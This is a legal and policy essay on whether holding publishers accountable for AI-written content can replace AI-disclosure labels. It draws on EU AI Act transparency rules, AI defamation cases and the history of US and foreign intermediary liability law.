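# Whether accountability for AI outputs can replace disclosure that they are AI-generated

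## Labelling AI output and answering for it

AI systems now write news reports, answer customers' questions and make realistic recordings of people, and some of what they produce is false. Lawmakers can respond in two main ways. They can require disclosure, which means telling the audience that a machine made the content or that they are dealing with a machine. They can also impose accountability, which means making an identifiable person or organisation answer for the content in court, to a regulator or to a professional body. The European Union does both, and people disagree about whether accountability can replace disclosure.

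Suppose a regional news site uses a language model to turn court press releases into articles, which it publishes. One release concerns a fraud trial at which a local builder will appear as a witness. The model confuses the roles, and the site reports that prosecutors have charged the builder with fraud. Two of the builder's customers cancel their contracts before anyone at the site learns of the mistake.

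The case is invented, but similar ones have happened. In 2024 Hoodline, an AI-powered local news site, reported that the district attorney of San Mateo County, California, faced a murder charge. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 825*, the error came from misreading a press release about a case that the district attorney's own office was prosecuting. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is suing Google over a false claim in an AI search summary that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The firm put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, according to 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a review of such disputes.

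Machine-written local news is also fairly common. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers through a detector made by Pangram Labs, which employs some of them. The detector flagged 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 as partly or wholly AI-written, against 1.7% at larger ones. The researchers read 200 flagged articles and found seven that disclosed the use of AI.

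Readers who noticed a label at the top of the builder story would learn how the site made the text, but not whether the builder committed fraud. They would have no more reason to doubt the fraud claim than the date of the trial. The builder would get nothing from the label, and the site would meet its labelling duty whether the story was true or false. The Miami New Times reported that Hoodline had already announced it would put an "AI" tag beside its writers' names.

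Liability is the legal form of accountability. If the builder can sue, he may recover his losses, and the site has a reason to check its next draft against the press release. But the reader learns nothing from this, because an article that the site would have to defend in court looks the same to her as one that nobody is accountable for.

### Forms of disclosure

When the audience is talking to a system, the relevant disclosure is a notice that it is AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that companies must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless a reasonably observant person would find it obvious. If the news site offered readers a chatbot, this notice would belong there, not on a finished article.

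Articles, pictures and recordings can instead carry a visible label, a notice that a person can see or hear without tools. Under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, the duty to label text covers AI-generated writing published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) counts the administration of justice among those matters, so the duty covers an AI-generated report of a fraud prosecution. The wording of labels is still in some dispute. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) describes a draft EU code with separate icons for AI-generated and AI-modified content, and argues that the line between material modification and minor assistance remains unsettled.

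A machine-readable mark is a watermark or metadata that software can detect but a reader may never see. The European Commission therefore does not let publishers of deepfakes substitute the mark for a visible label. Marks also get lost before reaching the audience. A screenshot of an image loses its metadata, and *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a test in which platforms labelled only 61% of uploads that carried standard marks, and commonly stripped the marks afterwards.

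An accuracy warning that covers a whole AI system doesn't help readers judge any particular answer, because it applies equally to all of them. The news app NewsBreak carried a story about a Christmas Day murder in Bridgeton, New Jersey, that police called entirely false (Al-Sibai, *Police Say AI-Generated Article About Local Murder Is "Entirely" Made Up*). According to Boing Boing (2024), the story ended with a notice that the content "was assisted by AI and may contain errors". Both the AI label and the warning were accurate, but neither showed readers that the murder had not taken place.

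### Forms of accountability

To win damages in the United States, the builder would have to prove fault as well as falsehood. According to the Daily Journal, a private person must show negligence, while a public figure must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The builder is a private person and so has an easier case than Hoodline's district attorney. Either would have to show fault in what people at the company did or failed to do, because a language model has no state of mind that a court could examine.

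In May 2026, a Munich court, LG München I (2026), issued an injunction forbidding Google to repeat a list of false statements about two publishing companies, which an AI search overview had linked to subscription scams. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. The overview's heading identified it as AI-made, so the damaging statements appeared alongside a visible label. An injunction does not compensate for contracts already lost.

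Breaches of the AI Act's disclosure rules can bring fines, paid to the state, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so disclosure itself depends on holding somebody accountable for the label. But these fines don't depend on whether the content is accurate. A site that labels the false builder story complies, while one that publishes an accurate but unlabelled and unchecked AI article on a court case breaks the rule. The Act also gives the builder no claim of his own. The Munich judges noted that it allows an affected party only to complain to the regulator, alongside any remedies under other law.

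Professional discipline can take away a lawyer's or doctor's licence to practise. Journalists in most countries don't have a licence, so discipline tends to come from their employer. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism* that the Danish newspaper Berlingske suspended a journalist whose article contained quotes and sources fabricated by an AI tool.

Editorial responsibility overlaps with these forms but is looser. In EU media law it means effective control over the selection and organisation of what a media service publishes. A person can hold it without being liable under national law for the result.

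### Who can change what the system does

In the builder story, the company selling the language model is the provider, because it develops the AI system and puts it on the market. The news site is the deployer, because it uses the system professionally. The AI Act defines a deployer by its authority over the system. The European Commission reads this as responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, including its outputs, and does not require technical control. The Commission gives the example of a media outlet whose editors use AI in covering current events. The individual journalists are not separate deployers, and neither is a platform that only hosts the article. A company that modifies someone else's system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name also becomes a provider.

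The site probably cannot retrain the model, but it controls much of what reaches readers. It chooses the model, and it can test several on old press releases whose facts it knows. It writes the instructions, which could require the model to quote the sentence behind each accusation. It also picks the sources, which matters because systems mix them up. The publishers in Munich, for example, argued that the overview had drawn in information about unrelated companies. Ordinary filtering software could hold back any draft with a private person's name near the word "fraud", and an editor could check those drafts against the press release. The site can also withdraw an article or switch the tool off.

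Human review is the most obvious of these measures, but it is less reliable than it sounds. Reporters at the newspaper chain McClatchy have to check machine-written copy against their own material, and the Columbia Journalism Review describes a mistake they missed. The company maintained that its journalists had reviewed the article and confirmed it was factual. Sometimes the promised review may not happen at all. Nota, which ran a network of AI-assisted local news sites, had assured Axios that its editorial staff fact-checked and wrote every story (*AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found*, 2026). The journalism institute Poynter then found more than 70 examples of material lifted from other outlets, and one contributor said he had used Nota's tools to rewrite those outlets' stories.

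Liability can make a site safer only by getting its publisher to use one or more of these measures. A labelling duty doesn't change the use of any of them, unless the publisher fears that readers will avoid labelled articles and improves the copy so that it doesn't need a label or so that readers accept it despite the label.

### Before harm and after it

A labelling duty applies to true and false articles alike from the moment of publication, and a regulator can enforce it even if nobody has been harmed. The builder can claim damages only after the story has harmed him, and he then has to find a lawyer and prove his case. Even a preliminary order, which courts issue through a faster procedure, can take months to get. The Munich publishers sent Google their complaint on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address and pointed them to an online form,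 then asked for more information on 24 February. The court issued its preliminary order on 28 May, almost four months after the complaint.

Liability affects what a site does before any harm occurs only if the site expects someone to sue and win. A site that thinks the builder cannot afford a lawyer has little reason to check.

Disclosure and accountability can each come early or late, though. The Financial Times added a note about AI use to a column it had already published. A legislator could make accountability come early by requiring sites to check every crime report against its source and fining those that skip the check. The argument that labels are better than lawsuits because they act sooner therefore supports early rules in general, including some that don't involve a label.

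### Replace it for what?

Whether accountability can replace disclosure depends on the content, the harm and the deployer. The builder story contains a checkable claim, so a careful editor can find and remove the error. But no amount of checking can make a cloned recording of a politician's voice genuine, and the problem is that listeners don't know it is synthetic. The Commission does not treat a news summary that a chatbot produces for a single user as published text, so the labelling duty for articles does not apply, though such summaries can still contain damaging falsehoods. Tedone (2026) recounts the case of Mark Walters, an American radio host whom ChatGPT falsely linked to embezzlement when a journalist asked it to summarise a lawsuit.

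The builder is also unusually well placed to hold someone accountable, because he is identifiable, has suffered a loss and has a reason to complain. In October 2026, according to Tobitt, OpenAI disclosed that operators in Iran had used ChatGPT in placing almost 100 articles with about a dozen news outlets under seven invented names. Readers did not know who was addressing them, and it is hard to see how any of them could have proved a loss in court.

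The deployer matters because a right to sue is of little use if the victim cannot find the defendant or the defendant cannot pay. The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning saw his photograph on Microsoft's MSN portal above a headline about a broadcaster on trial for alleged sexual misconduct. He faced no such charge. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that a news site in India had produced the article with a chatbot, and that Fanning sued both the site and Microsoft in Ireland. A small publisher abroad is a much less promising defendant than a regional news site with an office in the builder's town. Disclosure rules also have to assign responsibility. *AI Watermarking* (2026) lists as an open question who should have to disclose, and in which contexts.

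Comparing the two instruments also requires a measure of safer behaviour, which here counts both the harmful or false outputs that reach people and the lawful, useful outputs lost in preventing them. Suppose the news site publishes 1,000 AI-written articles a year, of which 200 are court reports. Twenty articles contain a false accusation, 15 of them among the court reports. If an editor checks the court reports and corrects 12 of the 15, eight false articles remain and no sound reports are lost. If the site stops covering the courts, only five false articles remain, but 185 sound reports are lost. Counting false articles alone would favour dropping court coverage. A label affects the count less directly, through readers who discount the false story and perhaps the true ones beside it.

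How much weight to give the losses is a matter of judgement. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, want companies to answer for what their AI systems tell people, and accept that this may make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable to run. Someone who could not afford a human lawyer might be less willing to accept that loss, at least if the AI lawyer's advice were usually right.

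Newspapers already disagree about disclosure. In August 2026 the Financial Times added a note to a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, who had broken the paper's rules by using AI to condense his draft. Less than two weeks later, as Tobitt recounts, the Wall Street Journal defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI without telling readers. Druckenmiller said, "My name is on the piece."

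Druckenmiller's reply is close to the argument that accountability can replace a label. On this view, once an identifiable person has checked a text and must answer for it, readers do not need to know that a machine helped to write it. The AI Act accepts a version of this for reviewed text on matters of public interest. Others want disclosure whoever is accountable, because they think people are entitled to know when content comes from a machine. Still others would let a warning limit liability, so that a company that has clearly told users its system can be wrong would owe less, or nothing, when it is.

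## How the law has treated publishers, distributors and platforms

Druckenmiller put his name on his column, but if it had defamed somebody, the Wall Street Journal would have been liable too, because a newspaper is responsible for what it prints, whoever wrote it. The law has been more lenient with bookshops, telephone companies and websites, which also carry other people's words. A business's liability has usually depended on how much control it had over the words and what it knew about them, and hardly at all on whether readers knew who wrote them.

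Suppose the regional news site opens a comment section, and an anonymous reader falsely claims under an article that the builder defrauds his customers. Whether the site is liable to the builder for a comment its staff didn't write depends on the country and on when it was posted.

### Newspapers, bookshops and telephone lines

American common law, which judges have built up case by case, separates publishers from distributors. Alan Rozenshtein's *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* (2023) takes the rules from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a standard summary of that law. A publisher, such as a newspaper, can be liable for a defamatory statement even if it did not know the statement was defamatory. A distributor, such as a bookshop or a library, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know. The same rule applies to a telegraph operator who sends a libellous message. A company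 that merely supplies the line can have more protection still. In Anderson v. New York Telephone (1974), New York's highest court held that a telephone company had not published the recorded accusations a customer played to callers, even though the victim had complained to the company.

Publishers used to be strictly liable, so even a careful newspaper had to pay damages. Since the 1960s and 1970s, the Supreme Court has also required plaintiffs to prove fault, which is why the builder must show negligence. But a newspaper still can't defend itself by saying nobody warned it, because judges expect its editors to read the paper before they print it.

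The classic argument for treating bookshops more leniently comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. California* (1959). A bookseller had been sentenced to jail under a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop, and the state courts required no proof that he knew what the book contained. Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, reasoned that a bookseller who faces punishment for books he has not read will stock only the books he has inspected. He can't inspect many, so lawful books will disappear from his shelves along with obscene ones. The prosecution had compared the ordinance with food laws, which punish sellers of bad food however careful they were. Brennan replied that the Constitution lets a state make grocers extremely cautious but protects the public's access to books.

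Brennan based this prediction on incentives and cited no evidence of shops cutting their stock. It is more convincing when the penalty is jail than when it is modest damages. The Court also left open whether a state could ever require a bookseller to investigate a suspicious book. Justice Black, who agreed with the result, thought the ruling protected very little, since a city could add a knowledge requirement to its ordinance and go on prosecuting.

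### CompuServe and Prodigy

Judges had to apply these categories to online services in the 1990s. One such service, CompuServe, had an outside contractor manage its forum for journalists. The forum carried a newsletter called Rumorville, and the owner of a competing news service sued CompuServe over statements in it. CompuServe had no opportunity to review the newsletter before it went online.

In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), Judge Leisure described CompuServe's service as an electronic library and held it to the same standard as a bookshop, according to extracts in *The CompuServe Case* (1992), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. CompuServe would be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements. The plaintiffs could not show that it did, and CompuServe won without a trial. He drew on Smith, although Smith was a criminal obscenity case and Cubby a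 civil defamation case.

Under Cubby, the news site would owe the builder nothing until he complained. After that, it would risk liability for leaving the comment up. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that this rule rewarded services for not looking at what was on their systems, because they could then truthfully deny knowing about it.

Prodigy, which had at least two million subscribers, chose to screen its users' posts and advertised itself as a family service that controlled its boards as a responsible newspaper would. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president of criminal fraud, and the firm sued. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court despite its name, listed the ways Prodigy controlled its boards: content guidelines, software that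 screened every post for offensive language, and volunteer-like "Board Leaders" who could delete posts and send the user an explanation.

Justice Ain distinguished Prodigy from CompuServe because Prodigy had told the public that it controlled its boards and had used software and people to do so (full opinion reprinted in the online newsletter Computer underground Digest, 1995). He therefore considered Prodigy a publisher, with a newspaper's responsibility for the posts. Prodigy objected that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many for anyone to read. Ain answered that incomplete control could still be editorial control.

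Oddly, a service that deleted defamatory messages faced more legal risk than one that left them online. Suppose that users of each service post 100 defamatory messages a month, and that Prodigy's staff delete 90 of them. Prodigy could be liable for the other ten even if nobody has warned it about them. CompuServe leaves all 100 online and isn't liable for any until somebody complains. The cheapest way for Prodigy to reduce its risk is to dismiss its moderators.

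Ain anticipated this objection. He agreed that online boards should generally count as distributors, but said Prodigy's position resulted from its own "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of editorial control. He reasoned that if families wanted a cleaner service, they would pay enough to cover its greater legal risk. That is more plausible for a magazine with a few dozen articles than for a service that would have to insure itself against 60,000 new messages every day.

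No jury decided whether the posts were false. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements*, Stratton Oakmont dropped the case and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned. By then, Congress was already working on a law.

### Section 230 and the end of liability after notice

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote the text that became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, in large part to undo the Prodigy ruling. Its main clause forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Under these rules, Prodigy could have deleted some messages without becoming responsible for the rest. The protection does not extend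 to federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

The text of Section 230 does not mention distributors, so it left open what happens after a complaint. The courts answered that question in Kenneth Zeran's case against AOL. Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, somebody posted an advertisement on an AOL board for T-shirts joking about the attack, with Zeran's home telephone number. He ran a business from that number and couldn't change it. He called AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing, and by the end of the month he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He argued that Section 230 removed only publisher liability, and that AOL should be liable as a distributor because it knew about the posts.

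In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson of the Fourth Circuit held that the immunity covers distributors too, because defamation law treats a distributor as one kind of publisher. He also thought that liability after notice would bring back the problems Congress had meant to remove. A service that received a complaint would have to investigate quickly and make a legal judgement. It would risk damages only if it kept the post, so it would tend to delete true posts along with false ones. Screening its boards would alert it to more doubtful posts and so increase its risk of liability. Complaints are also easy to send. Stratton Oakmont, whose head Jordan Belfort later went to prison for defrauding investors, could have sent one about every post that called the firm fraudulent.

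Rozenshtein accepts that notice liability would probably lead platforms to take down a lot of legitimate material, but he doubts that Congress minded. The same Act made it a crime to send indecent messages to minors, which would also have frightened platforms into removing lawful speech. Justice Ain had treated publishers and distributors as separate categories, so a Congress reacting to his ruling could have meant "publisher" in his narrow sense. Rozenshtein thinks the best argument for Zeran is the one about screening, because Congress clearly did want services to moderate. Courts have still followed Zeran, so in the United States the news site could leave the comment about the builder online indefinitely.

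Wilkinson stressed that the person who wrote a defamatory post remains accountable for it. Zeran never sued the author, whom nobody had identified. So even in the leading case, the immunity rested on the possibility of suing the author, which Zeran did not have in practice.

Section 230 immunity is valuable to companies partly because it ends lawsuits early, before they become expensive. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reduced that value in California v. Meta in August 2026. It treated Section 230 as a defence to liability and not as a right to avoid a lawsuit, so a company that loses the argument before a trial judge cannot appeal immediately. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects to the ruling. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* for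 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, expects platforms to face long and costly cases.

### Protection with conditions

For copyright, Congress chose a safe harbour, which protects a company only while it meets certain conditions. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website is not liable in damages for a user's infringing upload if it did not know of the infringement and removes the material promptly after a proper notice from the owner. It must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. The uploader can send a counter-notice, after which the site can put the material back unless the owner goes to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement in a notice can owe damages. On paper at least, this deals with Wilkinson's worry about free complaints. An American site may ignore the builder's letter about a false comment, but it risks losing its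 protection if it ignores a photographer's notice about a stolen picture.

The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 gave hosts conditional protection from liability for almost every kind of unlawful content. Hosts have no general duty to monitor what users post, according to Mondaq's *Toward a Two-Tier Liability Regime for Online Platforms*, but must remove illegal content quickly once they become aware of it. The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept this rule. According to the lawyers Cisse and O'Connell (2026), in *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?*, the Act also added a "good Samaritan" provision, under which a platform does not lose its protection merely because it looks for illegal content on its own initiative, so it avoids the penalty Prodigy faced for moderating.

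The newer Act also tries to improve the complaints. Platforms must give users reasons for a removal and let them contest it, and must stop processing notices from people who keep sending clearly unfounded ones. A notice counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If the builder writes only that the comment is untrue, the site cannot tell whether he cheats his customers, so his notice would not count unless he attached something like a judgment clearing him. A cautious site would probably delete the comment either way, as Wilkinson predicted.

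### Courts that moved responsibility back

In Delfi v. Estonia (2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 15 votes to 2 that Estonian courts had not violated freedom of expression by holding a news portal liable as a publisher for abusive comments. The comments, under an article about a ferry company, had been online for about six weeks when the portal received a complaint and deleted them the same day. The Estonian courts awarded the victim about €320. The European court relied on three facts: Delfi was a commercial publisher that invited comments, the commenters were hard to trace, and many of the comments were plainly unlawful threats or hate speech. A year later, in a Hungarian case, the same court protected sites that had hosted merely offensive comments. The accusation against the builder looks closer to the Hungarian comments than to the Estonian ones.

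The High Court of Australia went further in *Fairfax Media Publications Pty Ltd v Dylan Voller* (2021). Readers had left allegedly defamatory comments under stories about Voller that newspapers and broadcasters had posted on their Facebook pages. By five votes to two, according to DCC's *Will the comments section become a thing of the past?*, the judges held that encouraging and so assisting the comments made the companies publishers, whether or not they intended to publish anything defamatory. A publisher could still avoid liability through the defence of innocent dissemination. The law firm Ashurst advised the owners of such pages to limit comments as far as possible and monitor the rest. In 2024, New South Wales softened the rule with a defence for hosts that offer a simple way to complain and act on complaints within seven days.

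The EU's highest court has used data protection law to require online marketplaces to check some advertisements before publication. In 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia, falsely offering a woman's sexual services and including her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had copied it. The first court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award because Russmedia was only a host. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) makes such a marketplace responsible for the personal data in its advertisements, since they reach the public only through it. The marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and check whether the advertiser is the person concerned. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless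 the advertiser has that person's explicit consent or another exemption applies. The legal protection for hosts does not excuse the marketplace from these duties.

Cisse and O'Connell see little in the reasoning that limits it to advertisements, and ask whether a social network would have to check that both people in an engagement post had consented. That question is unsettled. Even a broad reading would not obviously help the builder, because the sensitive categories cover matters such as health, religion and sex life, while EU data law covers criminal allegations in a separate provision.

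Brazil used to give platforms more protection than the EU did. Under Article 19 of its 2014 internet law, a platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it (Agência Brasil, 2025). In June 2025 the Supreme Court held the article partly unconstitutional. One of the cases concerned a woman who had reported a fake Facebook profile that impersonated her and insulted her friends. Facebook had not removed it, according to the Global Network Initiative's *From Shield to Scrutiny*. Baker McKenzie's *The Supreme Court (STF) establishes that Article 19 of the Brazilian Internet* describes a wider rule requiring removal after notice, and a duty of care that makes platforms liable for systemic failures to deal with certain types of content. The judges kept the court-order rule for offences against honour, which include defamation, so a defamed builder in Brazil would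 still need a court order.

| Rule | When the business must answer for others' words | Expected effect on its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper at common law | From publication | Checks before printing |
| Bookshop, or CompuServe under Cubby | Once it knows or has reason to know | Carries a lot, avoids looking closely |
| Prodigy ruling | From posting, because it moderates | Stops moderating |
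| Section 230 after Zeran | Never, with a few exceptions | Moderates as it likes, has no legal reason to remove |
| US copyright rule, EU hosting rule | After notice or awareness, if it does not act | Removes on complaint, including some lawful posts |
| Voller | From posting, unless a defence applies | Closes or monitors comments |
| Russmedia | From publication, for sensitive data in advertisements | Checks identity, refuses doubtful advertisements |

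### Why generated text fits these rules badly

Someone other than the site accused the builder in the comment section. The press release called him a witness, and the accusation in the AI-written article first appeared in the model's draft. Most of the argument about immunity for generated text depends on this difference in where the accusation came from.

*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* covers only information from another "information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. On the most natural reading, a company whose model composes a new sentence is at least partly responsible for creating it. The magazine Reason treats the chatbot as the speaker. The Daily Journal argues that the law addresses third parties' information, not new assertions from an AI company's system. The Munich court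 that ruled against Google took a similar view under German law, classing the search overview as Google's own content.

The counter-argument, that a model only digests what other people have written, has some support in the statute, which protects providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or reorganise or translate it. A system that condenses press releases seems to fit that description. But the list only determines who may claim the protection, and the claimant must still show that the information came from somebody else. If the press release had wrongly named the builder as the defendant and the model had repeated the error, the accusation would have come from the prosecutors' office and the counter-argument would be fairly strong. It is much weaker where the model invented the accusation. The American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative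 AI* reports a stricter view, that even a paraphrase of other people's material is essentially the model's own speech.

Judges and legislators have already considered whether Section 230 immunity covers AI outputs. At the Supreme Court hearing in Gonzalez v. Google (2023), Justice Gorsuch suggested that an AI which writes poetry does more than pick, choose, analyse or digest content. The Court decided the case on other grounds. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that the question came up at this hearing and that the lawmakers who wrote Section 230 have commented on it. In 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny AI companies the immunity, but Congress did not pass it.

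The closest rulings so far concern fraudulent advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram (Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, 2026). Judge Seeborg decided two of them on the same day in March 2026. In Bouck v. Meta, investors alleged that the swindlers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates further text and images from an advertiser's message. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the swindlers' prompting, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta" and refused the Section 230 defence at that stage. In Suddeth v. Meta, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he dismissed the case under Section 230.

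Goldman, a law professor, reads Bouck as possibly meaning that Section 230 covers text a model repeats verbatim but not anything new. The ruling is modest evidence for that, since the judge was taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true and Meta never had to defend the claim at trial. In June the judge dismissed Bouck as well. The plaintiffs had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, but he reasoned that this would make it a securities fraud case, which federal law bars them from bringing under state law.

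The Daily Journal found no court that had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. In July 2026, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* described courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the protection at the start of such cases. No appeal court has settled whether Section 230 covers this output.

Section 230 also protects users of online services, so the news site might argue that the company selling the model provided the words. The phrase "in whole or in part" is again a problem for the site, because it chose the press release, wrote the instructions and decided to publish. A court could easily find that it had helped to create the article.

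Rules that depend on notice are hard to apply to generated text. The European hosting protection covers information that a user of the service provides, which describes a prompt better than an answer. A host can also resolve a complaint about a fixed post by deleting it, but after one chatbot answer is removed, the chatbot may give the next person who asks the same false answer in different words.

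Knowledge is also harder to establish when software reviews the content. Meta told Seeborg that an automated system had reviewed the fraudulent advertisements, so no employee had seen them. He found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the system. Goldman thinks the judge should have considered more carefully when a machine can be said to know something. The bookshop's standard can't work for automated services until courts decide that.

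Judge Wilkinson could at least point to the anonymous person who wrote the advertisements as someone Zeran could, in theory, sue. A false claim invented by a chatbot has no such author. If a court granted immunity to the company that runs the chatbot, the person it defamed would usually have nobody to sue, even in theory.

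## The case for accountability in place of a label

A false claim that a chatbot invents may have no author whom the victim can sue, but an article on a news site has a publisher. Many editors and lawyers think the publisher's responsibility is what matters. If a regional news site checks its court reports, publishes them under its own name and has to defend them in court if sued, they see no need for it to tell readers which software wrote the first draft. The AI Act contains a limited version of this view, and judges in England and the United States have been considering it for documents that lawyers file.

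### Why the name could matter more than the tool

Few readers will look up the court file on the builder's fraud trial. They rely on the news site, which has a reputation and money to lose if the report is wrong, and whose editor they can write to. Knowing that a machine wrote the draft helps them much less, because a careful editor can correct a bad machine draft, and human reporters also make mistakes, such as confusing a witness with a defendant when they are tired.

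Publishers have also never told readers much about who drafted what. Sub-editors rewrite reporters' copy, speechwriters write for ministers, and junior lawyers draft documents that a senior colleague signs. The Bar Council, which represents barristers (specialist courtroom lawyers) in England and Wales, made a similar comparison in its April 2026 reply to a consultation on AI in court documents. It said barristers must personally verify a document whether a colleague drafted it or software helped. Barristers don't have to declare that they used Westlaw, a legal database, and the Bar Council saw no principled reason to treat AI-assisted research differently, particularly since such databases increasingly contain AI.

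Any labelling rule has to specify how much AI use counts, which is difficult in practice. A reporter might write an article by hand and ask a model to shorten one paragraph, or accept a sentence that her word processor suggests. Where to draw the line will keep changing as software does. An editor who is accountable for the whole article is accountable for those sentences too, so nobody has to work out where they came from.

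Disclosure can also become an excuse. The Bar Council worried that an expert witness might declare that AI had gathered some data and then not feel the need to check it, although disclosing the use of a tool is not the same as using it properly. The Bar Council was responding to the Civil Justice Council's consultation paper, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, in which the working group feared that naming the AI tool on a document might suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the tool.

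Labelling everything would make the label less informative as well. The news site publishes 200 AI-written court reports a year, and an editor corrects 12 of the 15 false accusations in them. Suppose a rival site publishes 200 similar reports and checks none of them. If both sites must label, 18 of the 400 labelled reports, or 4.5%, contain a false accusation. If only unchecked reports need a label, 7.5% of the labelled reports contain one, against 1.5% of the unlabelled reports. Readers who knew the rule could then take the label as a sign that nobody had checked the article. The rival would also have a reason to start checking if it thought that labels put readers off. This assumes that a site which claims to check its articles really does.

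The comparison with human assistants is weaker than it looks, though. An editor can ask a trainee where an accusation came from, and the trainee may lose her job if she made it up. A language model faces no such penalty and may invent a source when asked for one. An editor therefore takes a bigger risk if she approves a machine draft as quickly as she would a trusted colleague's. The Bar Council accepted that some tools invent court cases, but thought the barrister's duty to verify sources was the right remedy. That is convincing for a case citation, which anybody with a law library can look up, but less so for a fact that only one person knows.

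### The exception in Article 50(4)

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required deployers to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under this rule, Druckenmiller's name on his column would not have exempted it unless someone had also examined what it said.

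In its guidelines of 20 July 2026, the European Commission describes human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by people who know the subject, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including the accuracy of its facts and the trustworthiness of its sources. Correcting spelling doesn't count, and neither does a quick approval, a review by another AI system or an editorial policy that nobody applies to the text.

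If the news site's editor only corrected the commas in the builder story, the site would have to label it. If she checked the story against the press release, the site would not have to label it, and she would probably notice that the builder was a witness. But she could check carefully and still miss the mistake. The site could then publish the false story without a label, and where the builder has to prove negligence, her check would help the site defend itself. The exception can therefore leave a reader without a label and a victim without damages, although it should make this rarer by getting more articles checked.

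The Commission's own examples show how it would draw the line:

| AI-generated or AI-manipulated text | Label needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a newspaper article, under the editor-in-chief's control | No | The newspaper's publisher holds editorial responsibility |
| Academic blog post that has passed internal peer review | No | The research centre that runs the blog is responsible |
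| Public safety warning that an official approved before release | No | The civil protection agency is responsible |
| Articles on EU policy that a website posts automatically | Yes | Nobody reviews them |
| Articles that a second AI system edits and a person checks for grammar | Yes | The person does not examine the substance |
| Self-published book on climate change, sold online | Yes | Nobody competent has reviewed it, and the shop does not either |

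None of the conditions requires a reviewer other than the person who prompted the model. A freelance journalist who knows the courts could apparently review her own AI draft and take responsibility for it. The climate book fails to qualify for the exception because nobody competent reviewed it, and the Commission does not object to self-publishing itself. A one-person site can therefore use the exception, but the person checking the draft may already believe it.

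A publisher can also lose the exception after the review. Suppose the editor approves the corrected builder story at noon, and an hour later the site's software uses a model to shorten it for its app. The Commission treats the new version as AI-generated, because a model has reworked the text since the editor approved it. The site must label it or, presumably, have somebody check it again. This is a sensible precaution, since the model could again call the witness a defendant, but it is a nuisance for publishers that generate summaries and translations automatically, because each version needs its own check.

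### What editorial responsibility means

According to the Commission, whoever holds editorial responsibility is ultimately legally responsible for publishing the text, including for the review. This can be an individual, an editorial board or a publishing company. The public should be able to find the responsible party's name and contact details easily, but a website can put them in its terms and conditions. The Commission is stricter about labels, and does not accept a notice in the terms of use, which people often don't read. So a lawyer can find out who is responsible, but few readers will see the name. The argument that readers rely on whoever stands behind a text is stronger for a newspaper they already know than for an unfamiliar site that names its owner only in the small print.

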